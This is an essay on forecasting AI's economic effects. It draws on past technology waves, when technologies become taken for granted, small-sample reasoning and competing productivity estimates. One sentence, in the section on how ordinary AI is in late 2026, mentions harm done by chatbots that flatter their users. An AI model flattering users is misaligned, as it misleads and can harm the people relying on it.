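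The *Annual Economic Report 2026* from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, compares the AI boom with the canal, railway, electricity and dot-com booms. In each earlier boom, a real breakthrough attracted more money than it could repay, and a recession followed. These booms are famous partly because they ended badly, so they don't show how likely the AI boom is to do the same. They are better evidence of how much harm a bust would do. Aldasoro and colleagues studied a wider set of investment booms and found that economic growth slowed by more than one percentage point on average after they ended, and slowed most after the dot-com boom.

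An AI crash would probably leave less usable infrastructure behind than the dot-com crash did. Fibre lasts for decades, but about 65 percent of Google's recent spending on technical infrastructure went on servers and networking equipment, which generally have useful lives of six years. Data-centre buildings would remain useful, but anyone who bought them cheaply in 2030 would soon need new chips.

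### What GDP leaves out

Company profits also exclude much of what users gained. GDP counts what people pay, so a family that bought a printed encyclopedia for $1,000 added that amount to consumer spending, while reading Wikipedia adds nothing. Advertising pays for search engines and social networks, but GDP counts it as a cost of selling the advertised goods and leaves out the free service users get.

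Erik Brynjolfsson, Avinash Collis and Felix Eggers tried to measure the missing value in *Using Massive Online Choice Experiments to Measure Changes in Well-Being* (2019). They asked Americans whether they would give up Facebook for a month in return for a sum of money, which varied from person to person. They then paid a few participants to give it up, so everyone had a reason to answer honestly. Half would give up Facebook for about $48 in 2016 and about $38 in 2017. In separate surveys with no real payments, the median person wanted $8,414 to give up email for a year and $17,530 to give up search engines.

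The Facebook figures are the most credible, because real money was at stake. The figure for search engines was more than half of the median American's annual income, and few people could have paid that much to keep using Google. It also partly reflects the fact that employers and friends expect everyone to be able to look things up, so a person who gave up search alone would suffer more than if everybody did. Even if the true values are a tenth as large, they are far more than users pay, which is nothing. AI is also coming to be worth more to many users than they pay for it, since most people use ChatGPT for free.

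### What people want the technology for

Diane Coyle argues in a blog post, *Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'* (3 December 2026), that economists spend too much time on how far AI will raise productivity and too little on what people will want the extra output for. Her example is a monk copying manuscripts in 1450, when Europe produced perhaps 50,000 a year. Within fifty years, its presses were printing millions of books. The monk might have predicted that printing would be the main source of growth from then on. Printing is now 0.5 percent of Britain's GDP, and electricity generation is about 2 percent.

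When a technology becomes very cheap, people may use much more of it and still spend less on it. If the price of an AI service falls by 90 percent and people use five times as much, total spending halves. People then spend the savings on other things, and growth depends on whether anyone offers something they value. Coyle expects much of that value to come from trust, human relationships and handmade goods.

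Her argument is a good reason not to judge AI by the future size of the AI industry, but it does not show that AI will have little effect on growth. Electricity is also a small industry, and nearly every other industry depends on it. She accepts that AI could greatly speed up discovery in fields such as health and energy, where many problems are unsolved and people would pay a lot for solutions. Her guess about relationships and handmade goods is also a forecast of products, the kind of forecast that has failed most often.

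### Where AI is in the sequence

The main AI products in late 2026 are chatbots, such as ChatGPT, and coding agents, which write and test software. Evans says businesses have had the most success so far with coding, customer support, marketing, back-office paperwork and data analysis. People did all of these before AI, so it is mostly still helping them do old work better.

Some uses of AI do more than speed up existing work. A coding agent makes programmers faster, but it also lets a shop owner who cannot program build her own software, much as VisiCalc let managers test their plans without a programmer. A company could also use AI to review every customer call and report what has changed since last month, a job no company would have hired enough people to do. AI has gone further still by solving open problems in mathematics that no person had solved, though nobody has built a large business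 on these solutions.

Industries that AI has already transformed are harder to find. Search is the obvious candidate, because a chatbot can answer a question without showing a page of links and advertisements. Google's search revenue grew by 12 percent year on year in the third quarter of 2026, down from 19 percent in the first, and Alphabet's shares fell by almost 13 percent in a day, partly because investors feared that AI was replacing search. Search revenue is still growing, but newspapers' advertising revenue was also still growing in the early 2000s, before it collapsed.

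The earlier waves offer some reason to expect that AI's largest businesses will come from uses that are small or unknown today, and that some of its current leaders will lose their position. They are much less useful for predicting which products and companies will succeed, or when. The sequence is defined so loosely that most successful products would fit it.

It is more useful for finding businesses that depend on a cost AI could remove. Evans's example is outsourcing in the Philippines, which employs about two million people and brings in 8 percent of the country's GDP by handling calls and paperwork for less than rich countries can. If AI does that work for almost nothing, these firms could decline as New York's taxis did. But if clients still want a person who understands their business, the same workers could use AI to sell them more, and the industry could hold up as hotels did.

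## When a technology stops being remarkable

People who hail a car by phone or stream an album seldom think of it as new technology any more. It is natural to expect AI to become just as ordinary. A forecaster relying on this needs to know how long the change took for PCs, the Internet and mobile phones, and whether most of a technology's effects have already happened by the time people stop thinking of it as new.

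### Taking a technology for granted

The sociologist Rich Ling (2012), in *Taken for Grantedness*, compared the mobile phone with the clock and the car. He considers a technology taken for granted when people expect one another to use it, so that refusing has consequences. Ling (2014), in *The mobile phone (and texts) as a taken for granted mediation*, gives the example of collecting someone from a station. The driver assumes that the passenger has a phone and will call to say exactly when and where to meet. A passenger without one causes extra trouble and may get a mild telling-off.

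*Mobile Technologies of Social Mediation* (Bruns, 2013), a set of notes on a talk by Ling, lists his four conditions for a technology to stop being remarkable. It must have a critical mass of users, people must share a belief that using it is sensible or right, it must change how daily life works, and people must expect each other to use it. Clock time meets all four. Nearly everyone can tell the time, most people think lateness is rude, schools and trains run to timetables, and anyone who ignores the clock keeps others waiting.

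Familiarity is a much weaker condition than this. Everyone knows what a helicopter is, but nobody expects other people to own one. High adoption is not enough either. Most American kitchens have a microwave oven, but a family without one inconveniences only itself. *The Taken-for-Grantedness of Technologies as Social Facts* (Bruns, 2008) reports that Ling used a looser standard in a 2008 lecture, which included refrigerators and spectacles. His later conditions would exclude both, and they are more useful to a forecaster because people who are inconvenienced tend to complain or change what they do.

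Mark Weiser, a computer scientist at Xerox's PARC laboratory, wrote in *The Computer for the 21st Century* (1991) that the most profound technologies disappear. He meant that people stop noticing things they have learned well enough, as when they take in a street sign without being aware of reading it. A typical car of the time had 22 electric motors, and a driver who turned on the wipers had no reason to think about any of them. Weiser thought the computer, by contrast, was still "largely in a world of its own," even though firms had sold more than 50 million PCs.

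Weiser's idea is about whether people notice a technology, while Ling's is about whether they expect each other to use it. A technology can meet either condition without the other. Drivers ignore the motors in their cars, but nobody blames a friend for not using one. Friends do expect each other to use mobile phones, which constantly interrupt them. Weiser expected hundreds of computers in every room, including notepad-sized screens that people would pick up and leave lying around like scrap paper. He thought a pad that had to travel with its owner would be a failure, but phones became indispensable even though people have to carry them.

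### How households tame a device

Roger Silverstone, Eric Hirsch and David Morley studied how unfamiliar machines become part of a home, a process they called domestication, after the taming of wild animals. *Roger Silverstone's legacies* (Haddon, 2007) describes the four processes they identified, illustrated here with an imaginary family's first PC. Appropriation is how the family manages the PC's arrival, including the argument over whether to buy it. Objectification is where they put it, perhaps in the living room so that the parents can see the screen. Incorporation is how they fit it into their routines, such as homework before games. Conversion is how they show it to other people, and the impression they hope to make.

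The original project produced case studies of 20 families. Later studies looked at teleworkers, single parents and people around retirement age, and at why some middle-class households turned down cable television. The researchers paid close attention to rules and quarrels, so they could see why a household might buy a device and then give up on it. The studies are small and detailed, and Haddon, who worked on several of them, admits that much of the material never reached a wide audience. A forecaster can learn from them what to look for after the purchase, but not how often or how quickly domestication succeeds.

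People often domesticate a technology before others expect them to have it, but the pressure can also come first. In *Mobile communication and ethics*, Ling and McEwen (2010) quote a man they call Kjell, who was about to buy a mobile phone in 1995. He complained that it enslaved him but said he had accepted "its ugliness."

Phone manners took even longer to develop. People evidently expected one another to be reachable well before they agreed on when it was rude to answer. In a 2009 survey of 1,304 American teenagers, more than 90 percent agreed that their phones kept them in touch with people, but they also found the calls irritating and the phone a burden to carry. A student in Toronto described opening her ringing phone and watching her friends' faces to see whether she should answer.

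### Dating the change

If Ling is right about the drawbacks of refusing a technology, non-users should have to explain themselves, and services should stop offering alternatives to it. Statisticians may stop asking who uses the technology because the answer is no longer very informative. The word for it may also fall out of use, as "horseless carriage" did, or lose its special status.

Of the three technologies, the mobile phone has the clearest record of becoming ordinary. In March 2003, The Christian Science Monitor's *I'll remain cellphone free, with glee* gave one man's reasons for not having one. On the day the iPhone went on sale in 2007, The New York Sun's *Cell Phone Holdouts* treated such people as a curiosity. By October 2009, 85 percent of American adults had a cellphone, and the New York Times was writing about the remaining "refuseniks", as the Benton Institute's *The Cell Refuseniks,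 an Ever-Shrinking Club* recounts. Time reported that drivers no longer stopped to help when a car broke down, because they assumed that everyone had a phone. Some of the burden of going without fell on other people. Steven Doin, a 17-year-old New Yorker who kept losing his phones, gave out his mother's number instead, and she told Newsday that being his secretary was "a little bit stressful".

Meanwhile, phone companies were getting rid of pay phones, the alternative to mobile phones. BellSouth left the business in 2001, and AT&T announced in December 2007 that it would give up its last 65,000 or so pay phones within about a year, according to CNN's *AT&T to hang up pay phones by end of 2008* (2007). The United States had about 2.6 million pay phones in 1998 and an estimated 1 million in 2007. *It’s The End of The Pay Phone as We Knew It* reports complaints that their removal would hurt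 people with low incomes or poor credit. So the removals could also hurt people who had not chosen to go without a mobile phone.

People took the mobile phone for granted before most of them had a smartphone. Ling pointed out in 2008 that the most popular phone in Norway was an old model that its maker no longer sold. People were marvelling at the iPhone at about the same time, so a new form of a technology can astonish people who already take the earlier form for granted.

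The best evidence that the PC stopped being remarkable is a gap in American government statistics. *Computer and Internet Use in the United States* (File 2013) reports that 61.8 percent of households had a computer in 2003, but the Census Bureau did not ask about computers in its 2007 and 2009 surveys of internet use. The report estimates the missing figures at 69.7 percent for 2007 and 74.1 percent for 2009 by assuming a steady ratio between computers and home internet connections. The question may have seemed unnecessary because the number of homes online was enough to estimate how many had a computer.

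But the Bureau brought the question back in 2010, when people were beginning to go online in other ways. A later Census report, which infoDOCKET (2018) excerpts, called the computer "a common feature of everyday life" in 2016, with 89 percent of households owning one. By then the Bureau counted smartphones as computers, so the computer that had become common was not necessarily a PC.

It is harder to say when the internet stopped being remarkable. In 2008 Ling was already treating it as something people could not easily do without. In 2013 the British government introduced its main welfare benefit, Universal Credit, on the assumption that most people would claim it online. The website Wired News stopped capitalizing "internet" in 2004, and the Associated Press, whose style many American newspapers follow, did the same in 2016.

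Statisticians can stop asking about a technology for reasons unrelated to how ordinary it has become, so the end of a British series on internet use is weak evidence that the internet had stopped being remarkable. *Internet users, UK* (2021), from the Office for National Statistics (ONS), reports that 92 percent of adults had recently used the internet in 2020. The ONS later discontinued the series and said that similar figures were available from the communications regulator. Mark Pont, of the body that oversees official statistics, had also welcomed a pause in 2020 because the existing figures left out important topics, such as the speed of broadband and who could get it.

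| Technology | First mass-market date | Signs used | Rough lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| PC | 1977 or 1981 | Census question dropped, 2007 | 26 to 30 years |
| Internet | 1991 or 1995 | Lower-case "internet", 2004 to 2016 | 9 to 25 years |
| Mobile phone | 1983 | Pay phones withdrawn from 2001, "refuseniks" in 2009 | 18 to 26 years |

The three technologies took about ten to thirty years to become ordinary. This range is very rough because each row depends on one or two events, nearly all of them American, and choosing different events could easily move a date by five years. The change was also gradual and came earlier for some groups than for others. In 1995, a retired farmer could refuse a PC, but an office worker probably could not. The range shows that none of the three was ordinary after four years, but it is too rough to support a claim that the lag has been shrinking.

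### Social media and electricity

People can keep arguing about a technology after they have come to take it for granted, as they have with social media. Facebook opened to the general public in 2006, and within a decade teenagers were expected to have a social media account. The controversy then grew. France banned phones in primary and lower secondary schools in 2018, and in December 2025 Australia began requiring the largest social media companies to keep children under 16 from holding accounts.

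Ling's definition helps explain why the opposition took this form. A parent who disliked social media in 2007 could keep a child off it. By 2017 that child might miss the class's group chat and half of its invitations, so it had become harder for one family to refuse. A rule that applies to every child removes most of that difficulty, because nobody expects a 13-year-old to use a service that 13-year-olds can't join. On this view, the bans came because social media had become ordinary, even though many of the parents who wanted them used it every day. According to Bruns's notes, Ling also said in 2008 that widespread use leads to further purchases, and that the stronger this loop becomes, the harder the technology is to steer.

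Social media also shows that people can get used to a technology before they understand its effects. Researchers still disagree about how much it harms teenagers, nearly twenty years after most teenagers could first sign up. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor insist that "normal" doesn't mean mundane or predictable. They point out that the car and social media both had effects that nobody could have predicted from the technology alone.

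Electricity is the opposite case, a technology that excites almost no one but has a very large effect. Weiser recalled that people once found it intimidating to have hundreds of volts running through their walls. Hardly anyone thinks about it now, yet almost every business would stop within hours without electricity. American factories had been using electric motors for more than thirty years when their productivity surged in the 1920s. Someone who judged electricity by how excited people still were about it would have thought its main effects were over just before the economic gains arrived. Boredom with AI would therefore be poor evidence that its effects were small, or that they had already happened.

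### The AI effect

People tend to stop calling a system AI once it works reliably, which makes it harder to date when AI stops being remarkable. This habit is known as the AI effect. The historian Pamela McCorduck called it an "odd paradox" because other fields kept absorbing AI's successes, leaving AI researchers with only the unsolved problems. A quip usually credited to the computer scientist Larry Tesler defines AI as whatever hasn't been done yet.

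Chess is the standard example. Many people thought playing it well required intelligence until IBM's Deep Blue beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Critics then said the machine had only searched through enormous numbers of moves. Similarly, reading printed text and recognising speech were once central problems in AI research and are now features that come with a phone.

When people stop being impressed by something a machine can do, they are sometimes just raising their standards, but sometimes they have learned something about the task. Before Deep Blue, it was reasonable to think that a machine could beat Kasparov only if it could also reason well about other things. Deep Blue beat him while being useless at nearly everything else, which showed that playing chess well doesn't require general reasoning. It is much harder to dismiss a chatbot as narrow when it can write software,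 explain a lease and solve a mathematics problem.

How long AI takes to become ordinary depends on what counts as AI. If the term includes spam filters, route planning and software that spots fraudulent card payments, people took a lot of AI for granted long before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and it makes no sense to start counting from then. If the term covers only what still seems impressive, AI can never become ordinary, because anything ordinary no longer counts as AI. A forecaster can avoid the problem by tracking when particular uses, such as drafting letters with a chatbot, begin and when they become ordinary, whether or not people call them AI.

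The label "AI" is also a less reliable sign than it used to be. When AI was out of fashion, some researchers avoided the term. Companies now have an incentive to use it, and they put it on products that would have had a plainer name ten years ago. The label could stay popular long after the technology has become routine, or fall out of use because customers are tired of the advertising.

### How ordinary AI is in late 2026

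By most of these signs, AI is widespread but people do not yet take it for granted. The share of working-age Americans who use AI is now about the same as the share of households that owned a computer in 2003, although the two figures measure different things. The Census Bureau dropped its question about computer ownership after 2003, while statisticians are still adding questions about AI.

Most working-age Americans still don't use AI every day, so people who don't use it rarely have to explain why. Some occupations are exceptions. A research computer scientist who refused to use AI would probably get puzzled questions, because most of her colleagues use it.

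Many scientific journals require authors to disclose whether they used AI to write a paper, though none asks about spellcheckers. Many teachers require the same disclosure from students. These rules may be the best single indication that AI writing is still contested, and their end would be a good sign that it had become ordinary.

Services have begun to send customers to AI first, but they have been slow to remove the option of reaching a person. Klarna, a Swedish payments company, said in 2024 that its chatbot was doing the work of 700 customer service agents. A year later, the company was hiring people again so that customers could always reach a human. Phone companies, by contrast, did not reinstall the pay phones they had removed, though one company's reversal doesn't establish a trend.

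AI also differs from the phone in a way that could delay this kind of pressure or change its form. A phone can't reach someone who doesn't have one, so every owner had a reason to want others to get one. If a colleague writes her reports without AI, nobody else has to do anything differently. The pressure is more likely to come from raised standards, as it did with the car. Once shops moved to the edge of town, people without cars had a harder time, even if none of their friends cared how they travelled. Likewise, an employer who sets deadlines assuming everyone uses AI makes it harder to refuse. Most employers don't seem to have done this yet, since many people who use AI for work still do so without their employer providing it.

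Young people's acceptance of AI depends sharply on how it is used. In autumn 2024, the Pew Research Center asked American teenagers about using ChatGPT for schoolwork. About 54 percent thought it was acceptable for researching a new topic, 29 percent for solving maths problems and 18 percent for writing essays. They accepted it most readily where it replaced a search engine and least where it did the work the teacher meant to assess. The percentages may well have risen in the two years since, but their order makes sense and will probably last longer.

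Adults were using AI more without becoming more comfortable with it. When Pew asked Americans in June 2025 about the growing use of AI in daily life, half were more concerned than excited, and only about one in ten were more excited than concerned. Using AI to look things up, draft routine text and write code is already unremarkable to many of the people who do it. AI companions are much more contested, and Narayanan and Kapoor say the companions' popularity surprised most observers, as did the harm done by chatbots that flatter their users.

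If AI took as long as the earlier waves, people would take it for granted between the early 2030s and the early 2050s. It could happen sooner for schoolwork, where students compare themselves with one another every week. Parents who object to AI would then face the same difficulty as parents who objected to social media, because their child would be competing with classmates who use AI. They would have a strong reason to ask the school for a rule that applies to everyone.

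## How much can be inferred from so few past cases

The forecast that people will take AI for granted between the early 2030s and the early 2050s is based on three past technologies, the PC, the internet and the mobile phone. Three is a very small sample, and a forecaster who started from other cases could reach a very different answer.

### Which past cases to use

Every new technology belongs to many classes of past cases, and the outside view includes no rule for choosing among them. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025), for example, compares AI with nuclear technology, the Industrial Revolution, and the sequence of PCs, the internet and mobile phones. The table shows four classes that people use in arguments about AI.

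| Reference class | Past cases | What they suggest for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Computing platforms | PC, internet, mobile phone | Most people use it within about 20 years; productivity surges for a decade, or not at all |
| General-purpose technologies | Between 3 and 24, depending on who counts | Large effects on the whole economy, spread over decades |
| Agricultural and industrial revolutions | 2 | Economic growth many times faster than today's |
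| Technologies once hailed as revolutionary | Nobody has counted | Probably not much |

Ben Garfinkel, who studies AI governance, puts AI in two of these classes in *The impact of artificial intelligence* (2023). He argues that it is becoming a general-purpose technology. Such technologies have usually led to broad economic, military and political change, but very gradually. But if AI eventually replaces human labour in most kinds of work, he thinks the closest precedents are the Industrial Revolution and the Neolithic Revolution, when people took up farming.

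On this view, choosing the class means first deciding whether AI will be able to do most human work. The history of the PC can't settle that, since no PC came close to doing so. The usual vocabulary doesn't help either. According to *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), researchers use "transformative AI" both for change on the scale of electricity and for change on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolutions, so people who agree that AI will be transformative may still expect very different things.

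Even the Industrial Revolution is not a clear precedent for rapid growth. Crafts (2021), in *Artificial intelligence as a general-purpose technology*, found that the essence of the revolution was a new method of invention, not rapid short-run productivity growth.

### The arithmetic of small samples

Suppose a forecaster has no reason to think that any one of the PC, the internet, the mobile phone and AI is more likely than the others to have the largest effect. Statisticians call such cases exchangeable. Each of the four then has the same chance of being the largest, so the chance that AI exceeds all three earlier waves is one in four. With *n* earlier cases,

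chance that the next case exceeds them all = 1 / (*n* + 1).

This works for any measure of size, as long as there are no ties, but the answer depends on how many past cases one counts. Three waves give 25 percent, and so do the three industrial revolutions (steam, electricity and computing) that Kishtainy counts. *AI Is Much More Evolutionary Than Revolutionary* (2025), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, counts "a half dozen or so" major general-purpose technologies in modern times, and six cases give 14 percent. The 2005 book by Lipsey, Carlaw and Bekar lists 24 over the whole of history, which gives 4 percent. A forecaster who gives AI a 10 percent chance of exceeding everything before it is in effect counting nine past cases.

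The 25 percent and the 4 percent are probabilities of different events, so both can be right. AI could outdo the PC, the internet and the mobile phone without outdoing writing, iron and electricity, which are also on the list of 24.

The classes do conflict when a forecaster uses them to answer the same question. Suppose historians ranked the 24 technologies by size and the largest computing wave came twelfth. If AI is exchangeable with all 24, it is equally likely to take any of the 25 places in the new ranking, and 12 of those are above that wave. The chance that AI exceeds the computing waves is then 12/25, or 48 percent, nearly twice the figure from the three waves alone. The chance is higher because the longer list includes technologies that mattered more than the PC.

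Ranking also doesn't show how much larger AI might be. Suppose that each doubling of size halves the number of technologies that exceed it. There is then a 2.5 percent chance that the next technology is more than ten times as large as the largest of the previous three. If sizes instead follow an exponential distribution, in which very large values are much rarer, the chance is about 0.35 percent. Three cases are too few to show which distribution is right, even though the chance is about seven times as high under the first as under the second.

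Similar arithmetic applies to outcomes that either happen or don't. Total American employment kept growing in the long run through all three waves. Under Laplace's rule of succession, which assumes that the forecaster knew nothing beforehand about how often this happens, the chance of it happening again after *n* waves out of *n* is (*n* + 1) / (*n* + 2), or 80 percent after three. That leaves a one-in-five chance that employment won't keep growing in the next wave, before the forecaster considers anything specific to AI.

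### Waves that ran on one another

The three waves are too closely related to count as three separate pieces of evidence. People first used the web on PCs, a smartphone is a small computer connected to the internet, and cheaper chips helped all three.

If the PC, the internet and the mobile phone were one long computing wave, there is only one past case, and the chance that AI exceeds it is one in two. If the PC and the internet count as one wave, because they shared a productivity surge, and the mobile phone counts as another, the chance that AI exceeds both is one in three. Treating the earlier waves as dependent on one another therefore makes a surprise from AI more likely, although people often cite those waves as a reason to expect none.

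This holds only if AI is separate from the three earlier waves, and in some ways it isn't. People reach ChatGPT through phones and the internet, and ITIF regards AI as a continuation of the digital industry's growth. If AI is tied to the three waves as closely as they are tied to one another, all four cases are still exchangeable, as the formula requires, and the answer is still 25 percent even though the cases aren't independent.

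Dependence does more damage to averages, such as the average time a technology takes to spread. If every pair of cases has the same correlation ρ, then

effective number of cases = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × ρ).

If the correlation between the three cases is 0.5, they tell us as much about the average as one and a half independent cases would, and the margin of error is about 40 percent wider than it would be with three independent cases. If the correlation is 1, they tell us only as much as one case. Nobody knows the true correlation, and three cases are far too few to estimate it.

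### Survivors, start dates and trends

Lists of past waves leave out technologies that failed. This omission matters less when one makes the forecast after a technology has gained many users. Suppose, with invented figures, that people hailed 100 technologies as revolutionary, 12 of them gained hundreds of millions of users, and 10 of those 12 became as important as the PC. In November 2022, a forecaster who knew only that people were hailing ChatGPT should have started from a 10 percent chance that AI would become as important as the PC. By 2026 AI had hundreds of millions of users, so the forecaster should compare it with the 12 and start from 10/12, or 83 percent.

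Even among technologies that spread widely, there is survivorship bias, because economists study the ones that seem to have raised growth. Television spread faster than the PC, but economists don't generally use it as a precedent when forecasting productivity.

Start dates can matter even more. The lag before productivity surged was about 36 years for electric motors in American factories, and 14 years from the IBM PC to the surge of 1995. The average is 25 years, which, counting from 2022, would put AI's surge in about 2047. But the lag fell by about 60 percent from electricity to the PC, and if it falls by as much again, AI's surge would come in about 2028.

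Now suppose the forecaster counts from 1951, when the US Census Bureau received its first UNIVAC, one of the earliest commercial computers. The computer's lag becomes 44 years, longer than electricity's, and extending that trend puts AI's surge in the 2070s. With two cases, a forecaster can get almost any date by changing one of the starting points.

The trend towards faster adoption has better support because it is based on more technologies. Epoch AI's trend for how long technologies take to reach 70 percent of American households gives about 13 years when extended to 2022, while the average of its figures for 1900 and 2000 is more than 28. A plain average therefore makes a new technology's adoption look much slower than it is likely to be. The 1/(*n* + 1) rule also fails when there is a trend, because if each technology spreads faster than the last, the newest is almost certain to be the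 fastest. However, there is no comparable evidence that the lag before productivity rises has been getting shorter.

### Growth modes and the very long run

The agricultural and industrial revolutions lead to the most dramatic forecast. The economist Robin Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, fitted curves to 54 estimates of world output over two million years. In his preferred model, output doubled every 224,000 years when people lived by hunting, every 909 years under farming and every 6.3 years under industry. (The actual economy was doubling about every 15 years, which he put down to a slow transition that was still under way.) Farming was therefore 246 times as fast as hunting, and industry 144 times as fast as farming. Applying the same ratios to the next mode gives doubling times of

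6.3 years / 246 = 1.3 weeks, or 6.3 years / 144 = 2.3 weeks.

An economy that doubled every two weeks would double 26 times in a year and end it 67 million times as large.

Hanson's own checks are a reason for caution. A second model, the sum of four exponential curves, fits the data almost as well but gives doubling times between 0.05 and 4 years. When he fitted both models to the data up to 1900, the four-curve model predicted that world output would grow 35-fold by 2000, close to the true figure of 37, while his preferred model predicted 22-fold. One of his methods for dating the next mode gave 1976 or 1996, both already past. He concluded that the timing was less reliable than the growth rates. In the abstract of a later version, he writes that the history only "weakly suggests" a new mode.

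Other researchers fit a single curve that keeps getting steeper. If the growth rate rises in proportion to the size of the economy, each doubling takes half as long as the one before. Doublings that take 100, 50, 25 years and so on all fit within 200 years, at which point the formula gives an infinite economy. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted such a curve to world population and found that the population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. When that date passed last month, the world had a little over eight billion people. Population growth had begun to slow by about 1970.

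Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, examined the data behind such curves and found very little evidence that growth had been accelerating in this way since the start of farming. As far as he could tell, one influential set of population estimates for 10,000 BC to 400 BC came from a single speculative paragraph in a much older book. He thought that a one-time jump around the Industrial Revolution fitted the evidence at least as well. In a reply, one reader accepted much of his criticism of the data but not his conclusion, arguing that growth clearly kept accelerating after 1500, the period with the best records.

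In Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth*, Holden Karnofsky says it seems undisputed that the modern phase of growth has been far shorter and faster than those before it, whether growth accelerated steadily or jumped. Coefficient Giving's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* includes an argument that relies on little more than this fact. Because growth has sped up greatly over history, a forecaster who doesn't trust any detailed explanation of why should give some probability to its speeding up greatly again. Two revolutions are a good reason not to put the chance of much faster growth at zero, but they are too few to show when it would start or how fast it would be.

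### A forecast from electricity and computers

Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, used two more recent cases to forecast AI's effect on productivity over ten years. They measured how much faster labour productivity grew while electricity spread in Europe and while digital technology spread in the United States.

| Case | Growth a year before | Growth a year during | Growth a year after | Rise |
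|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity, Europe | 1.8% (1899–1913) | 3.1% (1921–32) | 1.4% (1933–38) | 1.3 points |
| Digital technology, US | 1.4% (1984–95) | 2.2% (1996–2007) | 1.0% (2008–17) | 0.8 points |

If AI's effect is similar to that of these earlier technologies, it will add between 0.8 and 1.3 percentage points a year to growth in output per hour. After ten years, output per hour would be about 8 to 14 percent higher than without AI. This extra growth is expected to end once the whole economy has adopted AI.

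Aghion and Bunel's forecast is clear and readers can check every step, but it relies on cases in which productivity had surged. American productivity growth in 2008–17, when smartphones spread, was 0.4 points below its 1984–95 rate. Including that period as a third case would lower the average to about 0.6 points. Smartphones almost certainly did not cause the slowdown, but electricity and computers probably did not cause all of the earlier surges either. European economies, for instance, were still recovering from the First World War in 1921, which accounts for some of their growth.

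The choice of place also matters. Europe had no productivity surge like America's in the late 1990s, so a forecast based on the digital wave there would have shown little or no gain. In MS2Discovery's *Distinguished Visiting Speaker AI as an Innovation*, Jonathan Haskel of Imperial College London describes another estimate, based on the recent history of investment in software, research and other intangible assets. It suggests that AI will add up to 1 point a year in the United States but only about 0.3 in Europe. A forecast for Europe based on history could therefore be 1.3 points or 0.3, depending on which part of that history it uses.

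The timing of a forecast based on past cases also depends on the start date chosen. Aghion and Bunel say that electricity took about thirty years to raise productivity. They count thirty years from the 1990s, when machine learning became prominent, and conclude that AI's gains should arrive in the next few years. The same count would put the gains in the 2050s if it started with ChatGPT's release, or in 1986 if it started in 1956, when researchers first met under the name "artificial intelligence".

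### One formula and a tenfold difference

Economists can also forecast AI's effect without comparing it to any earlier technology. Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, did this in 2024 by starting from the tasks that make up the economy. If tasks that account for 5 percent of GDP become 20 percent cheaper, the economy can produce about 1 percent more with the same resources (0.05 × 0.20). His full formula is

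gain in total factor productivity = *E* × *P* × *S* × *L*.

*E* is the share of GDP that comes from tasks AI could affect, and *P* is the share of those tasks for which AI would be cost-effective within ten years. *S* is the saving in labour costs, and *L* is labour's share of the value produced, which converts the saving in labour costs into a saving in total cost.

In the second half of their paper, Aghion and Bunel put their own figures into the same formula and got a result ten times as large. The MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* presents the two versions side by side.

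| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| *E*, exposed share of GDP | 20% | 60% | 3.0 |
| *P*, share worth automating | 23% | 50% | 2.2 |
| *S*, labour cost saving | 27% | 40% | 1.5 |
| *L*, labour's share | 53.5% | 57% | 1.07 |
| Gain over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% | about 10 |

Spread over ten years, these gains come to 0.07 and 0.68 percentage points a year. The two estimates differ in several inputs, and the ratios between those inputs multiply to produce the gap.

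The largest disagreement is about exposure to AI. Acemoglu used a study that rated how much of each task AI could do. Aghion and Bunel preferred a study based on the abilities jobs require, which found that about 60 percent of American tasks were exposed. They assume that these tasks make up a similar share of GDP.

Even the same ratings can give very different answers. Arnon, in *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth*, used Acemoglu's ratings and got 40 percent instead of 20. The original study sorted tasks into five groups by how much of the work AI could do, and gave each group a score. Tasks where AI could do 50 to 90 percent of the work scored 0.5. Acemoglu counted only tasks where AI could do more than half the work, and he left this group out because he read 0.5 as exactly half. Arnon followed the original definition, so he included the group and gave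 it a weight of 70 percent. He also gave a higher weight to tasks where AI could do 90 to 99 percent of the work. His reading seems closer to what the ratings meant.

Both forecasts base the share of tasks worth automating on a study of computer vision, which found that AI would be cost-effective for 23 percent of exposed tasks at current costs. Acemoglu kept that figure for the whole decade. Aghion and Bunel assumed that computing costs would fall by 22 percent a year, which raises the share to about 50 percent. Acemoglu estimated the cost saving by averaging a 40 percent gain in a writing experiment with a 14 percent gain among customer service workers. Aghion and Bunel also included a 56 percent gain among programmers, and replaced the 14 percent with the customer service workers' later gain of about 25 percent.

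Aghion and Bunel give a range of 0.07 to 1.24 points a year and call 0.68 their median. But the 0.68 relies on an exposure figure near the top of the range they consider plausible and a cost saving at the very top of its range. Using the middle of each range gives about 0.43 points.

Acemoglu's figures already look too low. They imply that AI will profitably affect tasks worth 4.6 percent of GDP within ten years (0.20 × 0.23), whereas by mid-2026 Americans were using AI in 6.3 percent of their work hours. The two measures aren't equivalent, because using AI doesn't necessarily save money, but use is still growing. Aghion and Bunel's figures imply 30 percent of GDP, which would require much more growth in use.

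Arnon combines the task formula with the outside view. He estimates how much AI could eventually save, then assumes firms will adopt it at a pace based on PCs, the internet, smartphones and cloud computing. He forecasts that AI will make the economy 1.5 percent larger by 2035 and that its contribution to annual growth will peak at about 0.2 percentage points in the early 2030s. In his historical data, 40 to 50 percent of workers were using a new technology by the end of its first decade. AI reached 45 percent of American workers in three and a half years. The pace of adoption he took from history was therefore too slow, but his forecast of the economic effect may still be right, because workers so far use AI lightly.

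The formula can also produce much larger numbers. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), published by the AI company Anthropic, uses a similar calculation for three scenarios. According to Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026), AI is used for 4 percent of tasks by 2030 in the mildest scenario and nearly a third in the most extreme, and GDP is between 1.6 and 32 percent larger than it would be without AI. These are scenarios rather than predictions, but they show that the formula allows for very different outcomes.

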